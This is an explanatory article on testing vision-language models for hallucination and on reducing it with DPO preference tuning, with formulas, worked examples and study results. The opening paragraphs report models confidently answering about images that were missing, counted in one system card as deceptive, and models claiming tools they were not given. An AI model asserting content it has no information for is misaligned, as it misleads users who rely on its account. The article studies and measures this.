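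The improvement did not last. In OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published four months later, GPT-5.2 tried to answer 88.8% of the questions with missing images when the prompt set strict output requirements, up from 34.3% for GPT-5.1. The earlier 9% counted deceptive responses rather than attempts, so it is not directly comparable. OpenAI partly blames instructions such as "Only output an integer", which leave no room to say that the image is missing. But the rate also rose under lenient requirements, from 34.1% to 54%, so the format can't fully explain the increase. Misperception can't explain these failures, because there was no image to misread. The results suggest that rewards can reduce such unsupported answers and that other training pressures can bring them back.

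*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, describes tests for a broader category, "input hallucinations", in which a model invents the content of missing inputs or claims to have tools it was not given.

### Blur only the relevant part

A model may use the photograph in general and still ignore the one detail that matters. To test for this, Zhang (2026), in *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, blurred only the part of the image that the question was about. Software picked out the main noun in the question, such as "spoon" in "Is there a spoon in the image?", found the object and traced its outline. Zhang then measured how far the blur moved the model's probabilities for the next token:

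VSI = Σ p(w) × ln(p(w) ÷ p_blur(w))

Here p(w) is the probability of token w with the sharp image, p_blur(w) is its probability with the blurred one, and the sum runs over all tokens. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two distributions are identical. Zhang calls it the visual sensitivity index and counts a sample as insensitive if the value is below 0.05. For example, if blurring lowers the probability of "yes" from 90% to 80% and "no" has the remaining probability, the index is 0.037, so the sample counts as insensitive. If "yes" falls to 50%, the index is 0.37.

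Zhang tested six open models, from LLaVA-1.5-7B to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, on POPE, HallusionBench and MMVP, a benchmark of basic visual distinctions. Depending on the model and benchmark, 40% to 97% of samples were insensitive. The models still responded to the images as a whole. Of 200 samples tested with Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% were insensitive when Zhang blurred the relevant region, but only 6% when he blurred the entire image. The models also tended to be insensitive on the same samples (the average rank correlation between pairs of models was 0.40), so the cause lies partly in the questions and images rather than in any one model.

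An answer with a low index can still be right. A blurred spoon may still be recognisable, or the rest of the table may make the answer obvious. On POPE, Qwen3-VL got 10.5% of its least sensitive fifth of samples wrong and none of its most sensitive fifth. On MMVP, it got 15% of the least sensitive fifth wrong and 25% of the most sensitive fifth. The most useful cases for diagnosis are answers that are wrong, confident and insensitive. They typically made up 25–30% of the least sensitive fifth on HallusionBench and were rarest on POPE.

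The index is unreliable as a general error detector. AUROC, a common score for detectors, is the probability that a detector ranks a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, the index scored 0.57, while the model's own confidence scored 0.80. For Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a whole-image version of the index scored 0.85 on mathematics and 0.87 on science, but these tests had only 34 and 46 questions, respectively. The same version scored 0.29 for LLaVA-1.5-7B in mathematics, which means the more sensitive answers were more often wrong.

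Invented objects are harder to test because the image contains nothing to blur. If the software finds no fork, Zhang's procedure blurs the whole image, so the index no longer measures the influence of a single detail. In the knife example, a tester can blur the plate instead. If the model still answers "a fork" with the same confidence, the plate had little influence on the answer.

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) blurred whole images in seven steps, until even the outlines of objects disappeared, and counted the answers that stayed the same at every step. Averaged over twelve benchmarks, the share of unchanged answers was 32% for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, 29% for the seven-billion-parameter version and 48% for a later LLaVA model. In one case, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered that some cows were eating hay, though the correct label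 was grain. As the blur increased, its explanation shifted from what the picture showed to what cows usually eat.

Their results on RePOPE, a version of POPE with corrected labels, are harder to interpret. About half of the answers stayed the same, and 93.3% of these were correct, while accuracy on the full set fell from 92.7% to 56.8%. The team concludes that benchmarks give credit to answers that do not depend on visual detail. But a model that sensibly answered "no" whenever it couldn't make out an object would produce much the same numbers. Its original "no" answers, mostly correct, would stay the same, its "yes" answers would change to "no", and its overall accuracy would fall towards 50%.

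### Ask about the object directly

The third test is to ask a neutral yes/no question, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" If the model wrote "fork" in a description but now correctly answers "no", it had the information and did not use it. If it answers "yes", the cause is still unknown.

The wording must not take the fork for granted. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, built a benchmark called HalluScope to measure the effect of such wording. Each image comes with four questions. For a photograph of a baseball game, they are about a bat that is present, an unrelated object that is absent (a statue), a plausible object that is absent (a baseball cap), and a detail of that absent object: "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?" The last question counts as correct only if the model rejects the assumption that there is a cap. These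 are the percentages of correct answers on the set built from human-checked object labels:

| Model | Present object | Unrelated absent object | Plausible absent object | Question that assumes the absent object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8 | 91.1 | 54.6 | 6.3 |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5 | 85.6 | 61.2 | 29.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6 | 94.1 | 64.9 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5 | 97.9 | 86.8 | 59.3 |
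| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0 | 97.2 | 81.5 | 64.8 |

Khayatan and colleagues conclude that visual perception in multimodal language models is good enough and that most hallucinations come from learned associations and the wording of prompts. They describe reliability as increasingly a problem of alignment between modalities and propose preference tuning as the remedy.

The last column supports them. A model that correctly denies a cap when asked directly, and then describes its logo, has failed to use information it had. The gap between the second and third columns is weaker evidence. From the objects in the image, the benchmark picks the one most strongly associated with the absent cap. A model that recognised only "a baseball game" and guessed the rest would answer "yes" to the bat, "no" to the statue and "yes" to the cap. It would do well in the first two columns and badly in the third without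 seeing any object clearly. Batters also usually wear helmets, which look a lot like caps.

To distinguish poor perception from a strong prior, a tester can ask the model whether there is a fork in each of several similar photographs, half with a fork beside the knife and half without. If the model is more likely to answer "yes" when a fork is there, it is using at least some of the visual evidence. If its answers are unrelated to the forks, the model either can't detect them or doesn't use that information when it answers, and the remaining tests are needed to tell which.

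### Sample many answers

A model that gives the wrong answer once may give the right one on another try, so the tester asks "What is next to the knife?" many times with random sampling switched on. If the model gives the correct answer, "a plate", 10% of the time, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20 tries is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%.

The right answer can also turn up by luck, so the tester should draw the same number of samples without the image. If "a plate" appears in six of 20 answers with the image and in none without it, the image is contributing to the right answer, and preference tuning could strengthen that contribution. If it appears equally often with and without the image, the model is probably guessing. Sampling is a poor test for yes/no questions because random guessing is right half the time. If the right answer never appears under several differently worded prompts,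 as with the facts that Gekhman and colleagues counted as unknown, the model probably lacks the information or cannot retrieve it.

### Ask for the fact in text alone

The fifth test is for questions that need both sight and knowledge, such as the name of the restaurant in the ramen photograph. The tester leaves out the picture, describes the logo and bowl in words, and asks which ramen chain uses them. If the model now gives the right name, it has the knowledge, and the error came from misreading the clues in the picture or failing to connect them with that knowledge. If it gets the name wrong again, it needs knowledge that closer attention to the photograph can't supply. The test isn't useful for the fork example, which involves no fact about the world.

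### Probe the encoder

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from a model's internal vectors. If it succeeds on images it was not trained on, the vectors carry information about that property. To probe for forks, a tester would collect photographs of tables with knives, half of which also have forks, run them through the encoder and train the probe to tell the two halves apart. Every photograph needs a knife because otherwise the probe might learn to recognise tables laid for a meal rather than forks.

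Zhang took 83 samples on which blurring had barely changed Qwen3-VL's output and probed the encoders of all six models. The probes distinguished blurred images from sharp ones with accuracies of 0.72 to 0.79, but the blur changed the models' top answers on only 2% to 11% of the samples. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 0.72 and 6%. Zhang concludes that the encoders carry information about the blur but the language models fail to use it.

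This conclusion goes too far, because the probe detects the blur, not the answer. An encoder can register that part of a picture is unusually smooth without representing whether the object there is a fork or a spoon. The choice of sample also partly determines the result, since Zhang chose the 83 images because blurring them had little effect on one of the models. He subtracts the rate of changed answers from the probe's accuracy to get a "gap" of 0.66 to 0.71. But a probe that guessed at random would be right half the time, so a gap of about 0.4 or more would appear even if the encoders had not registered the blur. The experiment does establish that a visible change in the image reaches the encoder and often fails to affect the output.

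Zhou, Zhang and Wang come closer to testing for the answer itself. They used pairs of images from VLMBias, where one image is edited to change a familiar count, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three. On 197 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B counted correctly in 138 of the normal images but only six of the edited ones. In 131 of the 138 pairs where it counted the normal image correctly, it gave the same answer for the edited image.

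The team trained a separate probe for each layer of the language model to read the count from the vector for the last token of the prompt. They then examined the edited images on which the model had given the familiar count. In 49.8% of these cases for the three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL, and 62.5% for the seven-billion-parameter version, a reliable probe favoured the correct count at some middle layer before later layers settled on the familiar one. In these cases the evidence had passed through the encoder and the connector into the language model. This is the best evidence so far for the claim by Zhou, Cui and colleagues that models can have the information and not use it. The probes did not find the correct count in the remaining errors, which were about half of the total for the smaller model and over a third for the larger one. Those errors may have begun earlier, or the probes may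 have missed information that was there.

To see which layers affect the answer, the team ran the smaller Qwen on the normal image and, at one layer at a time, swapped in the last-token vector from the edited image. Swaps in the early layers had almost no effect, but this result is less conclusive because later layers could still read the normal image and overwrite the swapped vector. At layer 27 of 36, the average shift towards the edited count jumped from 0.067 to 0.223 logits. It reached 0.301 at the output, where the swap reproduces the model's full response to the edit. Adding a third leg therefore raised the odds of "three" against "two" by a factor of only about 1.35, which helps explain why the answer rarely changed.

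Reinforcement learning on VLMBias images raised the same model's accuracy on a set of edited images from 11.6% to 65.2%, although it updated only the language model. That would be hard to achieve if the encoder had lost the information about the animals' extra legs. However, the training images came from the same collection, so the model may have memorised some of the answers. Counting legs on edited animals is also very different from describing ordinary photographs, where most of the errors that concern users occur.

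### Errors that begin in the encoder

There is also good evidence that encoders miss things. According to Zhang, *Eyes Wide Shut?* by Tong and colleagues (2024) traced failures of perception to systematic blind spots in CLIP, the source of LLaVA's encoder. The same paper introduced MMVP, which uses pairs of images that CLIP has trouble telling apart. *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* by Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) lists further weaknesses from other studies: CLIP favours the overall scene over local detail, confuses objects that share high-level features, and has biases about the number and size of objects.

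They also cite evidence that some of these weaknesses are specific to the single summary vector that CLIP uses to compare a picture with a caption. LLaVA reads the vectors for individual patches, which may keep details that the summary loses. In their own experiments, they blocked the flow of information between the patches that show part of an animal, such as a cat's ear, and the rest of the image. Blocking it in both the encoder and the language model of LLaVA-1.5-13B made the part much harder to identify. When they blocked it only in the encoder, the language model recovered most of the loss. So a language model can use context to partly compensate for weak visual features, but it can't restore a detail that no patch captured. Filling in a part from its surroundings is also close to what produces an invented fork.

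Multimodal training can itself reduce the visual information that reaches the language model. In *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) compared the visual vectors that LLaVA-OneVision-7B passes to its language model with those of the original SigLIP, the model its encoder was trained from. LLaVA-OneVision's vectors did worse on all six visual tasks. When the task was to find the part of an image that matches the name of an object, they scored 51.1, compared with 59.1 for SigLIP. The best vectors inside the language model recovered part of the loss, reaching 54.6. The team measured LLaVA-OneVision's vectors after the connector, so the loss could have come from retraining the encoder, from the connector or from both.

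The same study also supports the other side. On questions about artistic style from BLINK, a benchmark of visual perception, in 33.3% of cases the language model contained the information for the right answer but did not output it. Placing text before the image also improved the visual vectors on three tasks. The language model reads from left to right, so the image vectors can reflect the question only if the question comes first. Moving the question is easy to try before any training.

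HallusionBench separates language hallucination from visual illusion, so it gives a rough idea of how common each is. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, ran LLaVA-1.5-7B on it and report 35% language hallucination, 42% visual illusion and 23% mixed. Faulty perception was the larger problem on this benchmark. The proportions may well differ for everyday photographs, because ordinary objects are easier to see correctly than the benchmark's charts, diagrams and optical illusions.

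Low resolution is the easiest fault of perception to check. When LLaVA-1.5 shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 336, a fork 300 pixels long becomes 25 pixels long, less than two patches. The tester can crop the original picture to the object and its surroundings and ask again. If the answer is now right, the model needed more pixels.

### Supplying knowledge, or admitting that it is missing

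When a model lacks a fact about the world, the direct remedy is retrieval, in which a system searches a collection of documents and gives the model the relevant passages. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) tested three commercial retrieval systems on 1,000 text-only factual questions. GPT-5.4 without retrieval got about 56% of them wrong, while the retrieval systems got 2–3% wrong. The test favoured retrieval because the team had collected one document for each question.

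For 18 of the questions, the document did not contain the answer. The systems should have declined, but they answered 17%, 22% and 98% of the time. CustomGPT.ai, which employs do Rosario and colleagues, sells the system with the lowest rate, though its lead over the second-best is too small to be meaningful. Many of the systems' answers were correct because the models had learned them in training, but nothing in the documents supported them. Retrieval therefore supplies missing facts but does not by itself make a model decline when it should. Photographs add a step that can fail, because a model that misreads the logo will look up the wrong restaurant.

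Developers have also used preference tuning against factual errors in text-only models. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues sampled several answers from a model, ranked them by how factual they appeared to be, and trained the model on the resulting pairs with DPO. One version of the ranking checked claims against reference texts. The other used only the model's own confidence and also reduced errors. Without an outside source of facts, it could only have made better use of what the model had already learned. In *FLAME* (2024), Lin and colleagues found that training on unfamiliar facts encourages hallucination. For factual questions, they therefore used the model's own answers as demonstrations instead of human-written ones, and added preference pairs that rewarded factual accuracy.

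Newer results from OpenAI point the same way. The company tested its reasoning models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, without web access. The last two columns here follow from the accuracy and error rates that it reports:

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Right when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
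| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| GPT-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |

The newer small model gave slightly fewer right answers than its predecessor and about a third as many wrong ones. Apparently it had learned to decline questions rather than learned more facts. The two models differ in much more than their training against hallucination, so the comparison can't show which change was responsible. It does show why a fall in errors doesn't prove that a model knows more. The same caution applies to the biographies in the study by Kang and colleagues, because a model can increase the share of true statements by leaving out doubtful ones.

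Current evidence suggests that preference tuning mainly changes which learned information a model includes in its answers. It may also add some facts when the preferred answers contain them, but this risks training the model to guess. If the fifth test shows that the model is missing a fact, developers should supply it through retrieval or train the model to answer "I don't know".

### Changing the output without training

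Decoding-time methods change how the model picks each token without changing its weights. Most of those for images use the missing-image test to correct the output. Visual contrastive decoding (VCD), for example, compares the model's predictions for the original image with those for a noisy copy and favours tokens that depend on the original. OPERA instead penalises the model for relying too heavily on a few tokens that summarise the text so far.

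In their 2026 study, Zhao and colleagues introduce a method called SAFE. At each step it runs the model twice, once normally and once with the visual vectors set to zero, and gives every candidate token w a grounding score:

score(w) = ln P(w | with image) − ln P(w | without image)

If "fork" has a probability of 30% with the image and 28% without it, its score is 0.07, and the image has contributed almost nothing. If "plate" has a probability of 30% with the image and 5% without it, its score is 1.79. SAFE penalises tokens with low scores, most strongly at the start of an answer. In LLaVA's descriptions, the average score fell from 0.39 in the first half to 0.07 in the second, which suggests that the text already written gains influence as a description gets longer.

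SAFE's benefits vary by benchmark. On MMHal-Bench, it cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's answers with a hallucination to 44%, against 74–83% for the other methods. This is a large gain, but the benchmark has only 96 questions and a single automated judge, which may favour SAFE's more cautious answers. On POPE's adversarial questions, SAFE reached an F1 of 82.5, compared with 76.5 for VCD and 82.3 for ordinary beam search, which tracks several candidate answers but does not correct for hallucination. In long descriptions, SAFE produced 16.0 hallucinated tokens per 100, compared with 16.2 for beam search.

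SAFE also needs roughly twice as much computation per answer as similar methods, and it can reduce accuracy when the answer depends on knowledge that is not in the picture. On the science questions of MMMU, a benchmark of university-level problems, accuracy was 23% with SAFE and 32% with ordinary sampling. A low grounding score on such questions may mean only that the model is using what it has learned about science. These methods make sense when the user can't retrain the model and the errors occur because the model fails to use available evidence. If a commercial model doesn't expose its token probabilities, users can only crop the picture, reword the question or place the question before the image.

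### From test results to a remedy

One result is rarely conclusive, and a model can make several kinds of error in one description. Before paying for training, developers should run the tests on a sample of real errors and see which pattern dominates:

| Test results | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A neutral question gets the right answer, or the right answer appears more often in samples with the image than without, or a probe finds it inside the language model | Unused evidence | Preference tuning towards grounded answers, provided that the training makes the model depend on the image; a decoding-time method if training is impossible |
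| The error persists under every prompt, the answers do not follow the object across similar photographs, and a probe for the object fails; or cropping the picture fixes the error | Weak sight | A better encoder or connector, higher resolution, or cropping |
| The model describes the picture correctly but gets the fact wrong, even in text alone | Missing world knowledge | Retrieval, or training to abstain |
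| The model gives confident details about a missing image or an illegible sign | Assertion without information | Rewards for admitting uncertainty, and prompts that allow "I can't tell" as an answer |

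## How preference tuning changes a model

For the photograph of the knife and the plate, a training pair would have "a knife and a plate" as the preferred answer and "a knife and a fork" as the rejected one. Most studies train on such pairs with DPO, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced. The derivation of DPO is short and explains the method's best-known weakness.

### From a choice to a loss

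Let m be the image, q the question and y an answer. The derivation starts from a reward r(m, q, y), a number that measures how good the answer is for that image and question. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, assumes that the choice between two answers depends only on the difference between their rewards. If y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, then

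P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ(r(m, q, y⁺) − r(m, q, y⁻))

The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference between two rewards into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%.

Training should raise the average reward without moving the model too far from where it began:

maximise: average of r(m, q, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training, π_ref is the reference model (the frozen copy from before tuning), and the average is over the answers π generates. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, also used in Zhang's blurring test, and it measures how far π has drifted from the reference. The developer chooses β, a positive number that sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to give the highest-scoring answer every time, even if it scored well only because of a flaw in the reward.

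This problem has an exact solution:

π*(y | m, q) = π_ref(y | m, q) × e^(r(m, q, y) ÷ β) ÷ Z(m, q)

The ideal model π* multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(m, q), the sum of these products over all possible answers, makes the probabilities add up to 1. The objective equals β ln Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*). Only the second term depends on π, and the KL divergence is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best model.

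Nobody can compute Z, because it covers every possible answer. DPO avoids the problem by solving the equation for the reward:

r(m, q, y) = β ln(π*(y | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y | m, q)) + β ln Z(m, q)

An answer's reward is therefore a log ratio, which compares its probability under the ideal model with its probability under the reference, plus a term that depends only on the image and question. Both answers in a pair share the same image and question, so the Z terms cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO then puts the model in training in place of π* and makes the recorded choices as probable as possible:

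margin = β ln(π(y⁺ | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | m, q)) − β ln(π(y⁻ | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y⁻ | m, q))

loss = −ln σ(margin)

In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) write the loss in this form for multimodal models. The only change from the text version is that m is added alongside q. The formula does not force the preference to depend on the image, which image-contrast terms are meant to fix.

### A worked example

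Suppose β is 0.1. The table gives the log-probabilities of the two answers under the reference model and after two possible courses of training.

| | Reference | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a knife and a plate" (preferred) | −12.0 | −11.5 | −14.0 |
| "a knife and a fork" (rejected) | −10.0 | −13.0 | −17.5 |
| Margin | 0 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.533 | 0.455 |

At the start, π and π_ref are identical, so the margin is 0 and the loss is ln 2, or 0.693. The reference model gives the wrong answer about seven times the probability of the right one. In outcome 1, the log-probability of the preferred answer rises by 0.5 and that of the rejected answer falls by 3.0, so the margin is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0 = 0.35. The right answer is now 4.5 times as likely as the wrong one, as the developer wanted.

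Outcome 2 has a lower loss, even though the preferred answer is about seven times less likely than under the reference model. The rejected answer is about 1,800 times less likely, and the loss depends only on how much one answer's probability changed relative to the other's.

### When both answers become less likely

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers while training lowers the loss. It is common in DPO. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier papers that observed it, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) found the same fall on held-out test data.

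Probabilities must add up to 1, so what the two answers lose goes to answers that are not in the pair. The effect on a captioning model depends on which answers gain. If they are rewordings such as "a plate and a knife", the change is harmless. If the model moves towards "a knife", its hallucination score improves but its object coverage falls. If it moves towards "a knife and a spoon", it replaces one invented object with another. The DPO loss on this pair can be the same in all three cases, because both answers begin with "a knife and a". The probability of those shared words cancels in the margin, so the loss depends only on the odds of "plate" against "fork" after them.

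Razin and colleagues showed that preference tuning can sharply reduce the probability of the preferred answer. They first trained small text-only models on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as little as 0.01, while the probability of "Yes" rose. In a more realistic test, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Their theory predicts a larger fall when the model represents the two answers similarly. This is a concern for hallucination work, which commonly pairs an answer with a lightly corrected copy.

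The evidence for multimodal models is less clear. In *ACPO*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tuned InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 proprietary pairs. They describe the probabilities of both answers as collapsing under DPO and blame this for hallucination. But in their measurements, the reward of the preferred answers rose, then fell back to about +2, while the reward of the rejected answers fell to −25. At β = 0.1, a reward of +2 means that the preferred answers' log-probability was still 20 higher than under the reference, so there was no displacement as Razin and colleagues define it. The 14-billion-parameter model's POPE score nevertheless fell from 88.5 to 86.9, so something other than a net loss of likelihood must have contributed.

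### Anchoring the preferred answer

A direct remedy is to add a second loss that depends on the preferred answer alone. Wang and colleagues use

anchor loss = −ln σ(β ln(π(y⁺ | m, q) ÷ π_ref(y⁺ | m, q)) − δ)

and set δ to 0, which encourages the model to keep the preferred answer at least as likely as it was under the reference. In the example, the anchor loss is 0.668 for outcome 1 and 0.798 for outcome 2. Adding the DPO loss gives totals of 1.20 and 1.25, so outcome 1 is now the better one. The anchor makes a falling likelihood expensive, though it doesn't rule it out.

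The anchor's measured benefit is modest. Wang and colleagues measured how often detailed descriptions from Bunny, a three-billion-parameter model, contained an invented object. The rate was 44.3% with plain DPO and 40.3% with the anchor added. Adding only an image-contrast term lowered it to 34.3%, and adding both lowered it to 27.0%.

Other teams get a similar effect with different formulas. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data for Effective Hallucination Mitigation* (2025) adds a likelihood loss on the preferred answer, with a weight of 0.2. ACPO instead weakens the push against the rejected answer once the margin is large enough. With ACPO, the reward for the preferred answer settled near +10, and the larger model's POPE score rose to 89.2. Razin and colleagues found in their refusal experiments that removing the pairs whose two answers the model represented most similarly worked better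 than adding a likelihood term.

### Why not just imitate correct answers?

Supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answer, with loss −ln π(y⁺ | m, q). Suppose it raises the log-probability of "a knife and a plate" from −12.0 to −11.0 and leaves "a knife and a fork" at −10.0. The loss has improved, but the model still assigns the fork answer 2.7 times the probability of the plate answer. Making "plate" more likely takes some probability from other words, including "fork", but no term in the loss specifically penalizes "fork" as the mistake.

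Yu and colleagues compared several kinds of training on Muffin, a model with a 13-billion-parameter language part. Human annotators marked the errors in its answers to 146 questions. The team also tried imitating a stronger model, by fine-tuning on 1,200 long image descriptions that GPT-4V had written. These are the percentages of answers with each kind of hallucination:

| Training | Any kind | Objects | Positions | Numbers |
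|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Muffin) | 74.7 | 33.6 | 16.4 | 26.0 |
| Human answers from VQAv2 | 65.1 | 34.3 | 17.1 | 17.1 |
| GPT-4V's descriptions | 75.3 | 45.2 | 10.3 | 20.6 |
| Correction pairs with plain DPO | 57.5 | 21.9 | 11.6 | 11.6 |
| Correction pairs with extra weight on corrected segments | 55.5 | 21.9 | 7.5 | 14.4 |

The human answers mainly reduced counting errors and did not reduce invented objects. The full recipe combines these answers with correction pairs, and only training with the pairs made invented objects less common. Imitating GPT-4V made invented objects more common than in the original model, although errors about position and number fell. On MMHal-Bench, imitation still cut the share of hallucinated answers from 68.8% to 62.5%, but the full recipe cut it to 52.1%.

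The team adopts Schulman's explanation that training a model on answers beyond its abilities teaches it to make things up. After learning to imitate GPT-4V, the model mentioned 1.8 times as many objects, which also gave it more chances to be wrong. The comparison does not isolate the value of rejected answers, because the preferred answers differ too. GPT-4V wrote one set from scratch, and the other is Muffin's own answers with the errors corrected.

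*Continual SFT Matches Multimodal RLHF with Negative Supervision* (2024) comes closer to isolating the effect of training on errors. Further fine-tuning on correct answers alone harmed the model or barely helped. When the training also included information about errors, fine-tuning beat every preference method in the comparison, including DPO. This suggests that the model needs to learn what to avoid, and that DPO is only one way to teach it.

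Code completion provides a counterexample. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), fine-tuning on the preferred completions alone matched the best method that used both preferred and rejected completions, while DPO collapsed. The paper attributes this partly to carefully chosen data and partly to the task, which requires the model to stop at the right place, whereas DPO can encourage it to keep going. Fine-tuning and preference tuning also work well together. *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies* (2026) first fine-tunes on the preferred answers, then uses the resulting model as the reference for preference tuning.

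### Choosing the settings

Published settings vary widely, as these examples show. The 180,000-pair runs come from Qiu, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *DA-DPO*.

| Study | Model | Pairs | β | Learning rate | Weights trained | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Muffin | 1,400 | 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | All | 7 |
| Wang and colleagues | Bunny, LLaVA-1.5-7B | 10,000 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | LoRA, rank 64 | 3 |
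| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 180,000 | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | LoRA, rank 32 | 1 |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 180,000 | 0.2 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | All | 1 |
| Huang and colleagues | InternVL3 8B and 14B | 320,000 | 0.1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Language model only | 1 |

β controls how far the model can usefully move. A margin of 2 brings the loss down to 0.127. With β = 0.5, the odds between the two answers must change by a factor of 55 to reach it, and with β = 0.1 by a factor of nearly 500 million. A β that is too small therefore invites drift and overfitting, while one that is too large leaves the old habits mostly in place. *Optimizing LVLMs with On-Policy Data* uses 0.5 in a first round, for stability, and 0.1 in a second. Many teams simply inherit the value. *Uncertainty-Aware Exploratory Direct Preference Optimization for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), for example, sets β to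 0.1 "following previous works".

The learning rate sets the size of each update. If it is too low, the loss stays near 0.693. If it is too high, the log-probabilities of both answers can fall sharply and the model can lose general skills.

The right learning rate also depends on which weights the developer trains. LoRA, the usual adapter, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each chosen matrix. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 correction has about 3% as many numbers as the original. This saves memory, and switching the adapter off restores the reference model. In the table, adapter runs use rates of 2 × 10⁻⁶ or more, and runs that train the weights directly use 1 × 10⁻⁶ or less. A rate copied from an adapter run could be ten or twenty times too high for full training. An adapter that is too small may be unable to learn the change, while full training can alter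 more of the model than intended. Huang and colleagues also froze the connector, which would be a mistake if visual detail is lost there.

Developers usually train for several epochs (passes through the data) on small datasets and for one on large datasets. Too few epochs leave the model almost unchanged, and too many let it memorise the pairs. More pairs do not guarantee a better result. Wang and colleagues found that plain DPO did not improve steadily as they added data. Most of these problems don't show up in the loss alone, so developers should track the log ratios of preferred and rejected answers separately, on pairs held out from training.

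Preference tuning takes little computing time. Yu and colleagues needed less than an hour on eight A100 graphics processors. *Clearer Sight, Fewer Lies* (2026) trained on 8,000 examples for two epochs, at about two hours per epoch on four H20 processors. The larger runs by Qiu and colleagues took about 7 hours with adapters and 22 hours with full training. None of these models has more than 14 billion parameters, so their training settings are only a starting point for larger models.

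### Overfitting to easy pairs

Some pairs are much easier than others. A description that adds an elephant to a kitchen is much easier to reject than one that mistakes a fork for a spoon. Qiu and colleagues held out 10% of their pairs, sorted them into four groups by estimated difficulty and tracked the rewards during training. Under DPO, the rewards for easy pairs rose fastest, and those for the hardest pairs lagged throughout.

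DPO on this dataset also damaged LLaVA-1.5-7B's general abilities. Its accuracy fell from 62.0% to 45.3% on GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and from 66.1% to 57.8% on SEED-Bench, a broad multiple-choice test.

DA-DPO uses two existing models to estimate how easy each preference pair is. CLIP measures how much better the preferred answer matches the image, and LLaVA-1.5-7B measures how much more probability it assigns to that answer. The method converts both gaps to a scale from 0 to 1, takes their weighted average and adds 1. It then multiplies the pair's β by the result, so easier pairs get a larger β.

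This gives easy pairs more weight early in training and less weight later, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as giving them less weight. The push on a pair is proportional to its multiplier b times σ(−b × u), where u is the margin under ordinary DPO. At u = 0, the push is 0.5 for the hardest pairs (b = 1) and 1.0 for the easiest (b = 2). At u = 2, it is 0.12 for the hardest and 0.04 for the easiest. The push on the easiest pairs falls below the push on the hardest at a margin of about 0.9.

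On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the method reduced hallucination further than DPO and undid most of the damage:

| | Original | DPO | DA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER: answers with a hallucination (%) | 36.4 | 35.7 | 28.0 |
| AMBER: object coverage (%) | 51.0 | 58.4 | 57.4 |
| POPE (F1) | 85.8 | 84.3 | 85.9 |
| GQA (%) | 62.0 | 45.3 | 59.8 |
| SEED-Bench (%) | 66.1 | 57.8 | 64.8 |

Deleting the easiest 10%, 25% or 50% of pairs worked less well. GQA accuracy recovered to 53–56%, but SEED-Bench accuracy fell to 50–52%, lower than with all the pairs. The hardest pairs are not always the most useful, because in some of them the "rejected" answer is correct.

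The effect of the training data's difficulty depends on how difficulty is measured. The team sorted the data by CLIP's estimate of difficulty and trained on one quarter at a time. After training on either of the two harder quarters, 41–43% of descriptions contained invented objects, compared with 51–53% for the two easier quarters. When the data was sorted by LLaVA's estimate, the figures ranged from 42% to 48%, with no clear trend by difficulty.

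On the stronger LLaVA-OneVision-7B, DA-DPO cut the hallucination rate on AMBER from 70.4% to 51.8%, but object coverage also fell from 74.8% to 64.1%, so part of the improvement may come from the model naming fewer objects.

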